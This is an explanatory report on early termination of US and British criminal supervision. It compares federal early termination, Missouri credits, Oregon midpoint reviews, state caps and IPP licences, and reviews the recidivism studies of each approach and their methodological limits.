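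On 1 April 2026 the appeals court overturned the second and third refusals. It held that Congress had set a one-year waiting period, and that a judge can't lengthen it without connecting the extra time to the statutory factors for the particular person. The court left open whether the share of the term already served can matter when a judge does make that connection. By the time of the ruling, Collins had passed the halfway point of his term, so the custom had already kept him under supervision for as long as the judge wanted.

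Collins's lawyer said the custom was common among judges in the district. Other courts have had similar practices. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit rejected a judge's policy of refusing every request for early termination until the last twelve months of supervision. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit sent back a case in which the judge would not consider any request from a defendant.

A fixed waiting period has the advantage of treating everyone alike and letting people know when to apply. Oregon's midpoint review and the old parole guidelines share this advantage, but their rules were public and led to a decision about release when the date arrived. Under the Tennessee custom, the waiting period only determined when the judge would start reading requests.

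Plea agreements can block requests for early termination. In two studies Schuman cites, about two-thirds of federal plea agreements included a promise not to challenge the sentence in later proceedings. In *United States v. Damon* (2019), the appeals court in Philadelphia held that such a promise stopped a man from asking for early termination. Courts have allowed requests where the wording was narrower, and a prosecutor can choose not to enforce the promise. Schuman thinks the Damon ruling was wrong, because someone who asks to end supervision early is not claiming that the original sentence was a mistake. That seems right, since the law made the possibility of early termination part of the sentence from the start.

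### How much depends on the district

Cohen studied 296,023 successful closures in all 94 federal districts between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and a quarter of them came through early termination. After adjusting for people's risk scores, offences and length of term, the share was below 10 percent in some districts and above 50 percent in others. Cohen concludes that the differences most likely reflect local culture and policy preferences. He does not identify the districts, so a defendant can't use his figures to show that a particular court is unusually strict.

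A low risk score did not usually lead to early termination. Probation officers score each person with a standard risk tool. Among successful closures, 26 percent of people in the lowest category at their last assessment left early, compared with 27 percent in the next category up and 8 percent in the highest. About 95,000 people in the lowest category served their full terms. Some of those terms were too short to cut much, but the number is large enough to suggest that officers and judges were leaving many suitable people under supervision.

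Cohen found only small differences by race. Early termination accounted for 26 percent of successful closures among white people, 25 percent among Black people and 22 percent among Hispanic people. Missouri's eligibility rules produced a wider gap, although the two comparisons measure different things. Cohen's figures leave out everyone whose supervision ended in revocation, so they can't show whether one group was less likely to reach a successful closure.

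People with longer original terms left early much more often. Early termination accounted for 5 percent of successful closures among people with terms under a year and 53 percent among those with terms of five years or more. The 53 percent figure needs some caution because someone with a lifetime term can't complete it, so the case can only count as a successful closure if it ends early. The law is more generous to people with misdemeanours, yet they left early less often (15 percent) than people with felonies (25 percent), probably because their terms were shorter.

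In fiscal 2025, 18 percent of all closed cases nationally ended in early termination, or about 27 percent of those that closed without a revocation, which fits Cohen's series. Rates varied so much between districts that two people with the same risk score, offence and term could have had a one-in-ten chance of leaving supervision early in one district and a one-in-two chance in another.

### The 2025 guideline changes

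The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 835*, which took effect on 1 November 2025, was meant to fit supervised release to the individual. Judges previously had to order supervised release after almost any prison sentence of more than a year. Now, unless a statute requires it, they should order it only when an assessment of the person shows a need. The amendment also removed the minimum term for each class of felony, kept the maximums of five, three and one years for most offences, and asked judges to state their reasons in open court.

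A new policy statement, section 5D1.4, deals with early termination. After the first year, a judge "may" end supervision following an individual assessment and consultation with the prosecutor and the probation officer. The commission lists six factors that the judge may wish to consider:

- any violations that officers reported to the court
- the person's ability to manage their own life lawfully
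- substantial compliance with all the conditions
- involvement in constructive activities and support from other people
- a fall in the person's risk level, or a steady place in the lowest category
- whether ending supervision would endanger the public

The list includes substantial compliance, which a person can show despite a few minor breaches, but not exceptional conduct. It gives judges in every district the same questions to consider but sets no dates or weights for them, so judges can still reach opposite decisions on the same facts.

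The new text is weaker than the old on one point. The commission deleted commentary that encouraged courts to end supervision early in appropriate cases, such as when someone completes drug treatment. The new text encourages judges to review a person's conditions of supervision after release from prison, but it permits rather than encourages them to end supervision. The same section allows a judge to extend a term that is shorter than the legal maximum, so an assessment could leave someone worse off.

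The commission added a note encouraging judges to make sure victims receive notice and, where practicable, a chance to be heard before supervision ends or a condition that affects them changes, unless they have asked not to be told.

### The Safer Supervision Act

The U.S. Senate's *Safer Supervision Act of 2025* (2025), a bill, would remove the one-year wait for early termination. It would require the federal courts' administrative office to tell people under supervision, their lawyers and local public defenders about early termination after one year or half the term, whichever came first. It would also create a presumption of early termination at the halfway point, or after two-thirds of the term for people with violent offences.

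Under the Tennessee custom, no one could ask for release from supervision before the midpoint, and nothing had to happen when it arrived. The bill would let people ask earlier and create a presumption of release at the midpoint.

The presumption adds little, though, because it applies only if a judge finds that the person has shown good conduct and that ending supervision will not endanger the public. Under the bill, the presumption also does not limit the judge's discretion.

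Its other provisions would probably matter more. Under them, early termination does not require extraordinary conduct, and a plea agreement can't take away the right to ask for it. Schuman had criticised the 2023 version for not addressing plea agreements and for sending notice only after half the term, and the new text deals with both complaints. Judges could appoint a lawyer for the person but would not have to. Someone would still have to request termination, so the bill doesn't provide the automatic review that Schuman recommends.

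Prosecutors could object and present evidence, which the person under supervision could rebut, and victims would keep their usual legal rights. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to study how the funding formula for probation offices affects their willingness to recommend early termination. An office funded according to its caseload may have a reason to keep people under supervision who need little attention, and the study would test whether that happens.

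Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced the bill on 30 October 2025 with Democrat Christopher Coons and several Republicans as co-sponsors, according to the official record, GovInfo's *Safer Supervision Act of 2025* (2025). GovInfo lists a matching House bill from the next day, and both bills went to the judiciary committees. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *Safer Supervision Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page, still showed the Senate bill in committee, with no hearings or other activity.

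### Reviews on a set date

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Can Shorten Probation and Protect Public Safety* (2020) counted 22 states whose laws specify who can ask the court to end probation early. In 21 of them, the corrections or probation department or one of its officers could ask. Some of these states require the person on probation to complete part of the term first.

When reviews are scheduled, no one has to remember to ask for supervision to end. Montana reviews people at low risk of reoffending after nine months, those at medium risk after 12, those at moderate risk after 18 and those at high risk after 24. This focuses officials' attention on the people most likely to be released, but it also makes the review date depend on the accuracy of a risk score.

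Charts in the Utah Sentencing Commission's *2021 Supervision Length Guidelines* (2021) assign each person an initial length of supervision, which ends in a mandatory review, and an earlier date for considering early termination. The court or parole board decides based on the person's behaviour. Officers can ask for release before the earlier date.

Utah used to have credits as well. The Utah Sentencing Commission's *Supervision Length Guidelines Correction Notice* (2021) explains that the commission meant to replace them in the guidelines with early termination based on reduced risk. Some printed copies went out with the old text.

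Oregon made the same change in 2015. Its original credits took days off the term for days of compliance, so officers had to keep a running total for each person and adjust it after every breach. The midpoint review replaced that total with a single check. State law limits the reduction to half the term and requires at least six months of supervision.

The drawback of Oregon's simpler system was that a smaller share of people finished supervision early. Olsen and colleagues found that only 13 percent of eligible people in Oregon who completed supervision successfully in 2019 did so through earned discharge. In Missouri the figure was about 80 percent.

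Oregon's review process helps to explain the gap. A person has to meet its requirements on restitution, sanctions and the case plan by the same date. Someone who receives a sanction shortly before the review can lose the whole reduction, while a single violation report in Missouri usually delays discharge by about two weeks. Supervision also continues if the county doesn't agree to the discharge. In his survey of research on state programmes, Cohen identifies local officials and the need to pay every debt first as recurring obstacles, and both can arise in Oregon's review.

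The 13 percent figure doesn't separate people who failed the tests from people who met them but stayed under supervision. If most failed, Oregon's review may be working as intended by keeping people under supervision when their plans or payments are incomplete. If counties were not acting on the alerts, the review has the same weakness as the federal system.

### Legal caps

A cap avoids these problems because no official has to decide anything when the maximum arrives.

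California's Assembly Bill 1950, in force since 1 January 2021, has some of the shortest limits on probation, capping it at one year for most misdemeanours and two years for most felonies. Courts could previously impose three and five years, and sometimes more. The law exempts violent felonies and any offence for which another statute sets the length of probation, such as drink-driving or domestic violence. Large thefts have a three-year cap. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that the new limits also applied to people whose cases were still on appeal when the law took effect.

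Michigan lowered its general maximum term of felony probation from five years to three on 1 April 2021. A judge can extend the term by a year, up to twice, if the person has not yet met a specific rehabilitation goal or poses a specific and continuing risk to a victim. Many people can also seek a review for early discharge after half their term.

Since July 2021, Virginia law has limited supervised probation to five years after release from custody. Probation can last longer if the person needs more time to finish a court-ordered programme or still owes restitution.

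Minnesota's five-year cap on probation for most felonies took effect on 1 August 2023. Before that, a court could keep someone on probation for as long as the maximum prison sentence for the offence, sometimes decades. The cap excludes homicide and most sexual offences.

New York's Less Is More Act, signed in September 2021, is a credit law like Missouri's, though it is often listed with the caps. Unlike a cap, which sets the same limit regardless of violations, it takes 30 days off parole for every 30 days without one. A person with a clean record can therefore finish in about half the time, but a person with many violations serves longer.

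Prosecutors object that a cap ends supervision for a person who has failed several drug tests or ignored a treatment programme, just as it does for someone who has done everything the court asked. They also argue that a short cap leaves too little time to complete treatment or pay restitution, and that a judge who can't impose long probation may choose prison instead.

States have met the first two concerns with exceptions. In Michigan, a judge who extends supervision must name the unfinished goal or the particular risk. Virginia's exceptions are broader, and the one for restitution keeps poorer people under supervision for longer, as happens in Missouri. States can instead end supervision and let victims enforce the debt through the civil courts, as California does. Victims do lose something this way, because an officer who can threaten prison is likely to collect more reliably than a victim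 with a court order.

The worry that caps will send more people to prison is harder to answer, because a cap on probation doesn't stop judges from choosing prison instead. A fair test of a cap would have to compare sentences before and after the law, as well as what happens to people once their probation ends.

Victims also object to caps because they may lose protection when supervision ends. During supervision, a court can forbid contact with the victim and an officer can check that the person complies. A cap ends supervision automatically, so victims have no hearing at which to object. Legislatures respond by excluding from caps the offences in which continued contact is most dangerous. Victims can also seek a separate protective order, but they have to apply for it themselves. Discretionary systems can let victims give their views in each case, as the federal guidelines now encourage,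 though those views may not help much in predicting a new offence.

### Supervision without an end date

Federal law allows supervised release for life after certain sexual and terrorism offences, so some people have no end date. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that judges imposed lifetime supervision in 2 percent of supervised-release cases in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,000 people. Their prison sentences averaged 241 months (about 20 years). Sexual abuse accounted for 55 percent of these cases and child pornography for 39 percent.

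Until November 2025, the federal guidelines recommended the longest supervision term the law allowed for anyone convicted of a sexual offence, which often meant life. Amendment 835 removed that recommendation, so judges now set the length through the same individual assessment they use for everyone else.

Judges can also end life terms of supervision after one year. Cohen found that among people who left supervision early, those with sexual offences had the largest average reduction in their terms, at 37 months. But nobody has to review a life term, and an office policy like the one in Hale's case can stop an officer from recommending release. Even if Hale wins his federal case, he will still be under Tennessee's supervision for life.

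England and Wales once had a similar system and have largely given it up. From 2005 to 2012, courts there could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP). The judge set a minimum term, after which the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board decided that detention was no longer necessary to protect the public. Prisoners were then released on licence, the British term for supervision under conditions. The licence had no end date, and the Parole Board could not end it until ten years after the person's first release. Anyone who broke a condition could be recalled to prison for an indefinite period.

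Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012 but left it in place for people who already had it. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 then shortened the ten years to three, or two for people who were under 18 when convicted. After that period, the Justice Secretary must send the case to the Parole Board, which must end the licence unless it is satisfied that the public still needs it.

If the board keeps the licence in force, the licence still ends automatically once the person has spent two more years in the community without a recall. This provision took effect on 1 November 2024 and ended about 1,800 licences at once.

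The two stages use different evidence. The Parole Board considers whether the person is still dangerous, and it can wrongly judge a safe person dangerous or a dangerous person safe. The automatic rule then depends on whether the person has gone two years without a recall, and officials cannot refuse. Its weakness is that probation staff start the recall process, so a recall for a minor breach can restart the two years. The reform also did not help people whom the board had never released.

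The first stage resembles the five-year rule that Congress set for federal parole in 1976. Under both rules, the government has to argue for continuing supervision, whereas people serving federal life terms of supervision today have to argue for ending it.

| Design | Who decides | What counts | If nobody acts | How even the results are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal early termination | A judge, after a request | Conduct, the interest of justice and most sentencing factors | Supervision runs to its end date, or for life | From under 10 to over 50 percent of successful closures, depending on the district |
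| Missouri credits | Officials applying a formula | Months without a recorded breach, and restitution | The law still requires discharge, though mistakes can delay it | About 80 percent of eligible successful completions, with differences in what officers report |
| Oregon midpoint review | The county | Restitution, recent sanctions and progress on the case plan | Supervision continues | 13 percent of eligible successful completions in 2019 |
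| Cap, as in California | The legislature, in advance | The offence | Supervision ends | The same maximum for everyone in an offence group, although judges can set shorter terms |
| IPP licence since 2024 | The Parole Board, then the statute | Danger to the public, then two years without recall | The licence ends after the two years | The same periods for everyone, although a recall can restart the two years |

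## Are people released early convicted again more often?

Most studies find that people who leave supervision early commit new crimes about as often as similar people who stay longer. In Missouri and Oregon, people who finished under the earned-discharge laws had slightly more felony convictions than the comparison groups. In the federal system, people who left early had slightly fewer arrests. Most of these gaps are one or two people in a hundred. Nobody has released people early at random, so differences between the groups could produce gaps of that size in either direction.

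Each study also measures recidivism, meaning a new offence, in its own way. A new arrest is the broadest measure and includes some people who did nothing wrong. A new conviction is narrower, and a new prison admission is narrower still. Some researchers follow people for two years and others for three. It therefore makes little sense to compare rates across studies, and the useful comparison is between the two groups within each study.

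### How a matched comparison works

People who leave early already differ from those who don't. Among the federal cases that Cohen could follow for two years, 63 percent of those who left early had a drug conviction, compared with 41 percent of those who served their full terms. Only 5 percent of the early group had tested positive for more than one drug during supervision, compared with 11 percent of the others. A simple comparison of rearrest rates would partly reflect those differences.

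The usual remedy is a matched comparison, which pairs people who left early with similar people who stayed, based on recorded traits. Most researchers in this field use a version called propensity score matching. They use the records to fit a statistical model that estimates how likely each person was to leave early, then pair each person who did with someone who stayed but had nearly the same estimated chance. They set a maximum difference between the two chances, drop anyone who has no match within it, and compare reoffending in the two groups.

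Matching made the two groups in Cohen's data similar, as intended. Afterward, 57 percent of the early group and 58 percent of the full-term group had drug convictions. But matching excluded 13,775 people who left early and had no close enough partner. They tended to have long terms, so the matched results describe them less well.

Matching can only balance what is in the records. An officer may know that someone has a steady job and has cut off old friends, and a judge may have read a letter from the person's employer. If these facts affect both the decision to end supervision and the chance of a new crime, people who leave early will look safer than their matched partners for reasons unrelated to leaving early. Doleac and LaForest (2022), in *Community Supervision & Public Safety*, a review of research on probation and parole, warn that for this reason matching typically won't give a plausible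 estimate of cause and effect. They would rely on randomised trials, or on accidents of law and administration that cause similar people to be treated differently.

### Missouri before and after the credits

The Pew Charitable Trusts compared people who left supervision on credits between October 2012 and August 2015 with people whom Missouri had discharged between September 2007 and August 2010, before the credits existed. The two groups matched on age, sex, race, criminal history, risk level and type of offence. Within one year of discharge, 2.3 percent of the credit group had a new conviction, against 2.2 percent of the earlier group. Within two years, the figures were 5.7 and 5.6 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. Nonviolent offences made up 87 percent of the credit group's new crimes, about the same share as in the earlier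 group.

The two-year result is mostly evidence about ending supervision six months sooner, a much smaller change than the credits make today. It covers 12,716 people on credits, almost exactly the number who left supervision in the first year of the policy (12,821). Those people were already well into their terms when the credits began, and they shortened them by an average of only six months. People who left in the third year shortened theirs by 22 months.

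The comparison is also slightly biased in favour of the credits. About one in six of the eligible people who left supervision in those three years had earned no credits, some because a court refused and some because of violations. The credit group excluded these people, but the pre-2012 group would have included people like them, and Pew did not match the groups on violations during supervision.

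Pew had also helped to design the reform it was evaluating, and one of the evaluation's outside reviewers was the head of research at the corrections department that runs the credit program. These ties are a reason to want a second evaluation, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

Olsen and colleagues published a second study in 2022, with less favourable results. It was not wholly separate from the first, because Robin Olsen is also listed among the Pew staff who prepared the 2016 report. Its design was better in one respect, because it included everyone with an eligible offence who started supervision after the reform and finished it successfully, whether or not credits had shortened their term. This removes the advantage of selecting only people who had earned credits. The researchers also matched people on violations, needs scores, past convictions and past imprisonment, which produced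 11,121 pairs. The comparison group had started and finished supervision between 2008 and 2012.

Within three years of leaving supervision, 7.1 percent of the group under the credit law had a new felony sentence, compared with 5.9 percent of the earlier group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 2.6 percent had a new felony prison admission. The extra sentences therefore seem not to have involved prison, either because the crimes were less serious or because courts had become more lenient.

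Olsen and colleagues describe the gap in felony sentences as not substantial, but a reader could reasonably disagree, because the rate rose by about a fifth. About 11,400 eligible people finished supervision successfully in 2018, so a gap of 1.2 points would mean roughly 140 more people with a new felony sentence over the following three years. Credits took more than 17,000 years off supervision terms that year. If the credits caused the whole gap, Missouri had about one additional felony sentence for every 125 years of supervision it removed.

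The credits probably did not cause the whole gap, because the comparison group was unusual. Its members had sentences averaging 4.8 years, yet all of them started and finished supervision within a window of less than five years. Many must have left before their sentences ended, presumably because a judge or the parole board thought they were doing well. If so, the researchers were comparing ordinary people under the new law with an unusually promising group under the old one, which would make the credits look worse than they were.

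However, the researchers included people who started supervision as late as 2016, and their data stop in November 2019. Because of the two-year minimum, a person who started in 2016 could not have had three full years of freedom by then. If the analysis kept those people, it missed some of their later convictions, and the true gap is wider than 1.2 points.

Both Missouri studies also compare people from different periods, so any other change in the state during those years, such as in how often prosecutors brought felony charges, would look like an effect of the credits.

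Among people who left supervision on credits, the three-year felony reconviction rate was similar however early they left. This is mildly reassuring about the safety of larger reductions, although the people who earned the most time off also had long terms and few violations.

### Oregon's midpoint reviews

Olsen and colleagues compared 4,282 people in Oregon who left supervision through earned discharge with 4,282 matched people who finished successfully in some other way. All of them started supervision between 2014 and 2017. Within three years of starting, the earned-discharge group was more likely to have a new felony conviction (6.2 percent against 4.4 percent) but less likely to have a new conviction for either a felony or a misdemeanour (13.4 percent against 17.6 percent). Both differences were statistically significant. By subtraction, about 7 percent of the earned-discharge group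 and 13 percent of the others had only a misdemeanour conviction.

The researchers matched people on the time they actually spent under supervision, which was 21 months in one group and 19 in the other. Both groups had served about 64 percent of their sentences, and the comparison group had also left early, by other routes. The study therefore tests whether the way people leave supervision matters, and it provides little evidence about the effect of shortening it.

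Those other routes may explain the felony result. One is bench probation, in which the person still has conditions but no longer meets an officer. Officials typically move people onto it as a reward for doing well. Before any matching, people who moved to bench probation had the lowest felony reconviction rate, at 4 percent, and the shortest average time under supervision. Matching on a short time under supervision would tend to draw many of them into the comparison group. The earned-discharge group may have looked worse on felonies mainly because the people in the comparison group had been selected even more carefully.

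The lower rate for all convictions has a similar problem. Researchers in Oregon counted convictions over the 36 months from the start of supervision, and the average person in the study was under supervision for about 20 of those months. To earn discharge, a person must have gone six months without a sanction or a violation found by a court. Someone with a recent conviction would usually not qualify, so part of the difference in convictions comes from the rule itself.

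These results also predate January 2022, when Oregon began accepting a payment plan and a willingness to pay instead of full restitution, and opened earned discharge to some people on parole and post-prison supervision. People released under the wider rules may not do as well.

### Federal early termination

Baber and Johnson (2013), in *Early Termination of Supervision*, found by far the largest gap in any of these studies, and it favoured early release. They matched 1,436 people who left federal supervision early with 1,436 who served full terms, using cases that closed in fiscal 2008 and excluding people with violent or sexual offences. Within three years of leaving supervision, police had rearrested 10.2 percent of the early group and 19.2 percent of the full-term group. For major offences alone, the rates were 5.9 and 12.2 percent.

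Early termination is unlikely to have caused a gap that wide. The two groups were matched only on risk category, criminal history, sex, age and district, and not on drug tests, compliance during supervision or length of term. The early group also spent only about four months less under supervision, 24 months against 28, and it would be surprising if that halved anyone's chance of arrest. More likely, officers and judges had chosen well among people with the same scores.

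An earlier and smaller federal study had similar results. It matched 554 people who left supervision early in fiscal 2005 with 554 who did not. Over three years, 14.4 percent of the early group and 16.2 percent of the others faced new criminal charges. Only one person in the early group had a known conviction for a new violent offence.

Cohen repeated the comparison in 2024 with far more people and far more traits. He matched 45,251 pairs on the separate parts of the risk score, whether the person's risk level had changed during supervision, drug tests, offence, length of term, number of conditions, age, race, sex and year. Within two years of leaving supervision, 10 percent of the people released early had a new arrest, compared with 12 percent of those who served the full term. For violent offences, the rates were 2.9 and 3.2 percent.

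The gap in arrest rates was widest among people at moderate risk, at 24 percent against 28 percent. Among people at low risk the rates were 4 and 5 percent, and in the highest risk category they were essentially the same. Cohen calls all these differences negligible in size, although most of the differences in arrests of any kind were statistically significant.

Of the matched studies, Cohen's is the best test of shorter supervision. He matched people on the length of the term the judge had imposed, so the full-term group stayed under supervision longer, probably by more than a year. He cautions that traits missing from his data, such as the severity of a drug addiction, could account for the difference between the groups. He also thinks better matching is one reason his gap is narrower than Baber and Johnson's. If matching on more traits shrank the advantage of early release, matching on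 the unrecorded ones might shrink it further or reverse it.

The office that administers the federal courts produced all three federal studies, and it has encouraged early termination partly to save money. As in Missouri, the evaluators worked for an institution with an interest in the results.

Here are the main results together.

| Who left early | Measure | Early or credit group | Comparison group |
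|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, on credits, 2012–15 | New conviction within 1 year of leaving | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Missouri, on credits, 2012–15 | New conviction within 2 years of leaving | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Missouri, eligible for credits, started 2012–16 | New felony sentence within 3 years of leaving | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Missouri, eligible for credits, started 2012–16 | New felony prison admission within 3 years of leaving | 2.6% | 2.6% |
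| Oregon, earned discharge | New felony conviction within 3 years of starting | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Oregon, earned discharge | Any new conviction within 3 years of starting | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Federal, fiscal 2008 | Rearrest within 3 years of leaving | 10.2% | 19.2% |
| Federal, fiscal 2014–23 | Rearrest within 2 years of leaving | 10% | 12% |
| Federal, fiscal 2014–23 | Violent rearrest within 2 years of leaving | 2.9% | 3.2% |

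### What the matched comparisons leave out

All of these researchers compared only people who finished supervision successfully, leaving out everyone whose supervision ended in revocation. Cohen excluded 132,511 people whose cases closed unsuccessfully, most of them through revocation. In Missouri, fewer than half of the eligible people whose supervision ended in 2018 had completed it. Leaving these people out makes sense when comparing reconviction after early and full-term release, because a person who goes back to prison can't also leave early. But we can't tell from these studies whether the prospect of early release helps more people to finish.

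It also biases the comparison against early release. Suppose two people have five-year terms, one of them leaves on credits after 31 months, and both commit a crime in month 45. The crime committed by the person who left early counts as recidivism after early release. The other person is still on probation, so a court may well revoke it, and that person would then drop out of the study. Revocation removes many of the people who got into trouble late from the full-term group, so that group looks safer than it was.

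Selection biases the comparison in the other direction, because officials grant early release to the people they expect to do well. Nobody has measured either bias, so the direction of the net error is unknown. A fairer design would follow everyone from the same point, such as the first day they could have left supervision, and would still count people whose supervision a court later revoked.

New York City's probation department raised the share of people leaving early from 3 percent to 17 percent. According to Cohen, those who left early had lower rearrest rates than a similar group who served full terms. This increase makes it harder to attribute the result to releasing only the safest few, but the department still chose whom to release.

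### Studies that don't depend on who was chosen

Doleac and LaForest describe research by Zapryanova (2020) in Georgia, where courts assign cases to judges at random and parole guidelines have sharp cut-offs. As a result, similar people spent different amounts of time on parole. The extra time had no effect on returns to prison. This is the most direct evidence on the length of supervision, as opposed to how people leave it, and it is consistent with the matched studies.

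Banan (2022) compared people in North Carolina on either side of a cut-off that decided whether they left prison with or without supervision. In the short term, those under supervision committed slightly fewer new crimes, but they had more parole violations, which offset the reduction. In the long term there was no difference. The short-term reduction in crime suggests that supervision can prevent some offences while it lasts, which matters for the argument over early release. Doleac and LaForest describe this as ongoing work, so the estimate may change.

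Researchers have also used random assignment to judges to study the effects of whole sentences. They followed 1,003 people facing drug charges whom a court had randomly assigned to nine judicial calendars in 2002 and 2003. The judges on those calendars gave very different amounts of prison and probation. Over four years, neither prison nor probation seemed to deter later crime.

Illinois offers the closest thing to a test of a cap, since it shortened parole terms by rule and not according to each person's conduct. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) examines a reform that cut some parolees' terms from 12 months to 6. It compares the change in their outcomes with the change among parolees the reform did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences. This helps separate the reform's effect from statewide trends, which neither Missouri study could do.

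A working paper that has not been peer reviewed reports clear evidence that the reform reduced returns to prison. This benefits the people concerned, but it doesn't settle whether they committed fewer crimes. A person can also go back to prison for a technical violation, and six months of supervision leave half as much time to commit one as a year does.

No evaluation of how California's cap affects reoffending seems to exist yet. The cap was contentious from the start, and the dispute has continued without much evidence about crime. The California Senate's *AB 1950 analysis* records that the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 22. The *AB 1816 Factsheet* (2026), which sets out a legislator's criticism of the cap, argues that other states use reviews and extensions to account for a person's rehabilitation and risk.

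Researchers could measure the cap's effect by comparing people whose offences it covers with people whose offences it exempts, before and after January 2021. This would be difficult because the cap took effect during the pandemic, when arrests and court cases were far from normal, and because it also shortened terms that judges had already imposed. If judges also used jail more often, that would change who was on probation.

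So far, most estimates for general shortening of supervision are projections. For the Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Can Safely Cut Probation Terms* (2020), outside researchers used records from Oregon and South Carolina for 2009 to 2014 to ask whether people could have served less time without more recidivism. Cohen reports that more than 90 percent could have, and that the two states could have cut their average daily supervision populations by at least 32 percent. These people did not actually leave earlier, so the result depends on whether the researchers correctly predicted how they would have behaved. Cohen also says an assessment of probation reforms in Louisiana and Georgia found no danger to the public.

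#### Trials of lighter and heavier supervision

Trials with random assignment have mostly tested how closely officers supervise people. In Philadelphia in 2007 and 2008, researchers randomly assigned 1,559 people at low risk of a serious crime to ordinary supervision or a lighter version. People had about 4.5 office visits a year under ordinary supervision and 2.4 under the lighter version. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a page in the U.S. Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, reports no significant difference in recidivism, time to first rearrest or reincarceration.

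Heavier supervision does no better than lighter supervision at preventing reoffending. Doleac and LaForest report that Petersilia and Turner (1993) ran a trial of intensive supervision at several sites and found that it had no effect on new arrests but increased imprisonment for technical violations. A later trial in Philadelphia found that intensive probation had no effect on offending. In Los Angeles, intensive supervision left low-risk children under 15 notably worse off than ordinary probation did, and made no difference to other young people.

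The one sign that too little supervision does harm comes from LaForest's ongoing work on Pennsylvania parolees, which compares people whose risk scores fell just above and just below the cutoffs between supervision levels. At the cutoff between medium and high supervision, people who met an officer once a month returned to prison less often than people who met one twice a month. But at the cutoff between low and medium, people who met an officer monthly also returned less often than people who met one every three months. Closer monitoring can't explain the higher return rate among people seen every three months, because they had fewer chances to get caught breaking a condition.

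These trials support the view that frequent meetings add little for low-risk people, but they don't show what happens when supervision ends altogether. A person who sees an officer twice a year can still go to prison for breaking a condition, and early termination removes that threat. The Georgia and North Carolina results are better evidence about ending supervision.

The trials also can't show whether the chance to earn an earlier end makes people behave better. The nearest evidence comes from prisons. Kuziemko (2013) found that after Georgia removed parole for certain offences, affected prisoners broke more prison rules and returned to prison more often after release. Macdonald (2020) found that re-incarceration also rose when Arizona reduced opportunities for parole. If people on probation respond in the same way, credits could reduce crime among those still working towards release. The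 matched studies would all miss this effect because they count only people who finished.

### How much extra crime could these studies have missed?

The margin of error from chance alone is fairly small. A rough calculation from the published sample sizes gives a 95 percent range for each gap. Convictions within two years in Missouri were between about half a percentage point lower and just over half a point higher among people on credits. Felony sentences within three years were about 0.6 to 1.8 points higher under the credit law. Felony convictions in Oregon were about 1 to 3 points higher. Federal rearrests were 1.5 to 2.5 points lower in the early group.

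Those ranges don't fully answer the question, because the groups probably differed in more than how they left supervision. We can ask how large the other differences would have to be to hide a serious harm. Suppose early termination doubled a person's chance of rearrest. The 10 percent rate in Cohen's early group would then have been 5 percent if those people had stayed under supervision. But people with the same risk scores, offences and drug tests who did stay had a rate of 12 percent. Judges would therefore have had to pick, from among people who matched on those measures, a group less than half as likely to be arrested.

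Judges are probably not good enough at choosing low-risk people to hide a doubling of crime in these figures, since a person's risk score made less difference to early termination than the district did. A doubling is therefore very unlikely, but a rise of one or two rearrests per hundred people could be hidden. To hide a rise of one point, judges would only need to have chosen people about a quarter less likely to be arrested than their matched partners, and they might well manage that with the help of officers who know the people personally. The evidence is equally compatible with a small fall in crime.

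The studies also cover mostly people with drug and property offences. Baber and Johnson left out violent and sexual offences, and Missouri's law excludes many of the people who committed them. Cohen included these offences, but of the people in his matched sample who left supervision early, only about 3 percent had a violent offence, 1 percent had a sexual one, and about 1 percent were in the highest risk category. There is almost no direct evidence about what would happen if a legislature offered credits to people with serious violent or sexual offences.

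## Does good conduct under supervision show that supervision is no longer needed?

Good conduct under supervision is some evidence that supervision is no longer needed, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The studies of early release found small differences in reoffending but did not explain why they were small. There are at least four possible reasons. The prospect of leaving early may make people behave better. Months without a breach may show who was low-risk all along. Risk may fall with time, whatever officers do. Releasing some people may also give officers more time for the rest.

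More than one of these explanations may be true, but they have different implications. If the reward changes behaviour, taking it away would do harm. If risk simply falls with time, nobody needs to check conduct. Good conduct itself shows that a person can safely be left unsupervised only if months without violations distinguish low-risk people from others.

### Does the prospect of release change behaviour?

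People under supervision want to leave it. Petersilia (2007), in *Employ Behavioral Contracting for "Earned Discharge" Parole*, drew on dozens of her interviews with parolees, who consistently named release from parole as one of the strongest motivators to join rehabilitation programmes and keep attending. Wodahl, Garland and Mowen (2017), in *Understanding the Perceived Value of Incentives in Community Supervision*, surveyed 200 adults on probation, who rated compliance credits highest, ahead of a $50 fee waiver, fewer required reports to an officer and a $50 gift card. Praise and other forms of recognition came last.

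Staff mostly agree that credits motivate people. Corrections staff in Missouri told Olsen and colleagues that credits were an effective incentive, and staff in Oregon said that people who failed the midpoint review often worked to meet its requirements before a later one. These are opinions about what people value, and someone can want a reward very much and still behave the same way on a bad day.

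Credits may not work as well as people's enthusiasm for them suggests. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Incentives Can Improve Probation Success* (2023) explains that rewards work best when they are frequent and certain and come soon after the behaviour. People value distant rewards less, and those with criminal convictions tend to discount them more steeply than others do. Missouri's credits are frequent and fairly certain, but someone with a five-year term who earns a first credit in the second month gets nothing from it until about month 31. The reward is furthest away in the early months, when people are most likely to fail.

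There is little evidence on behaviour itself. Wodahl, Garland and colleagues (2011), in *Utilizing behavioral interventions to improve supervision outcomes in community-based corrections*, found that people did best when officers gave at least four rewards for every sanction. Reformers often quote the ratio from this study, but Pew points out that its data were more than 20 years old by 2023. Breno, Bhati and colleagues, in *Effective Probation Strategies to Respond to Signals of Poor Progress*, studied 32,335 people at moderate to high risk in North Carolina and linked success in the first six months to officers' use of incentives. In both studies, the causation may be partly reversed, because people who are doing well receive rewards and avoid sanctions.

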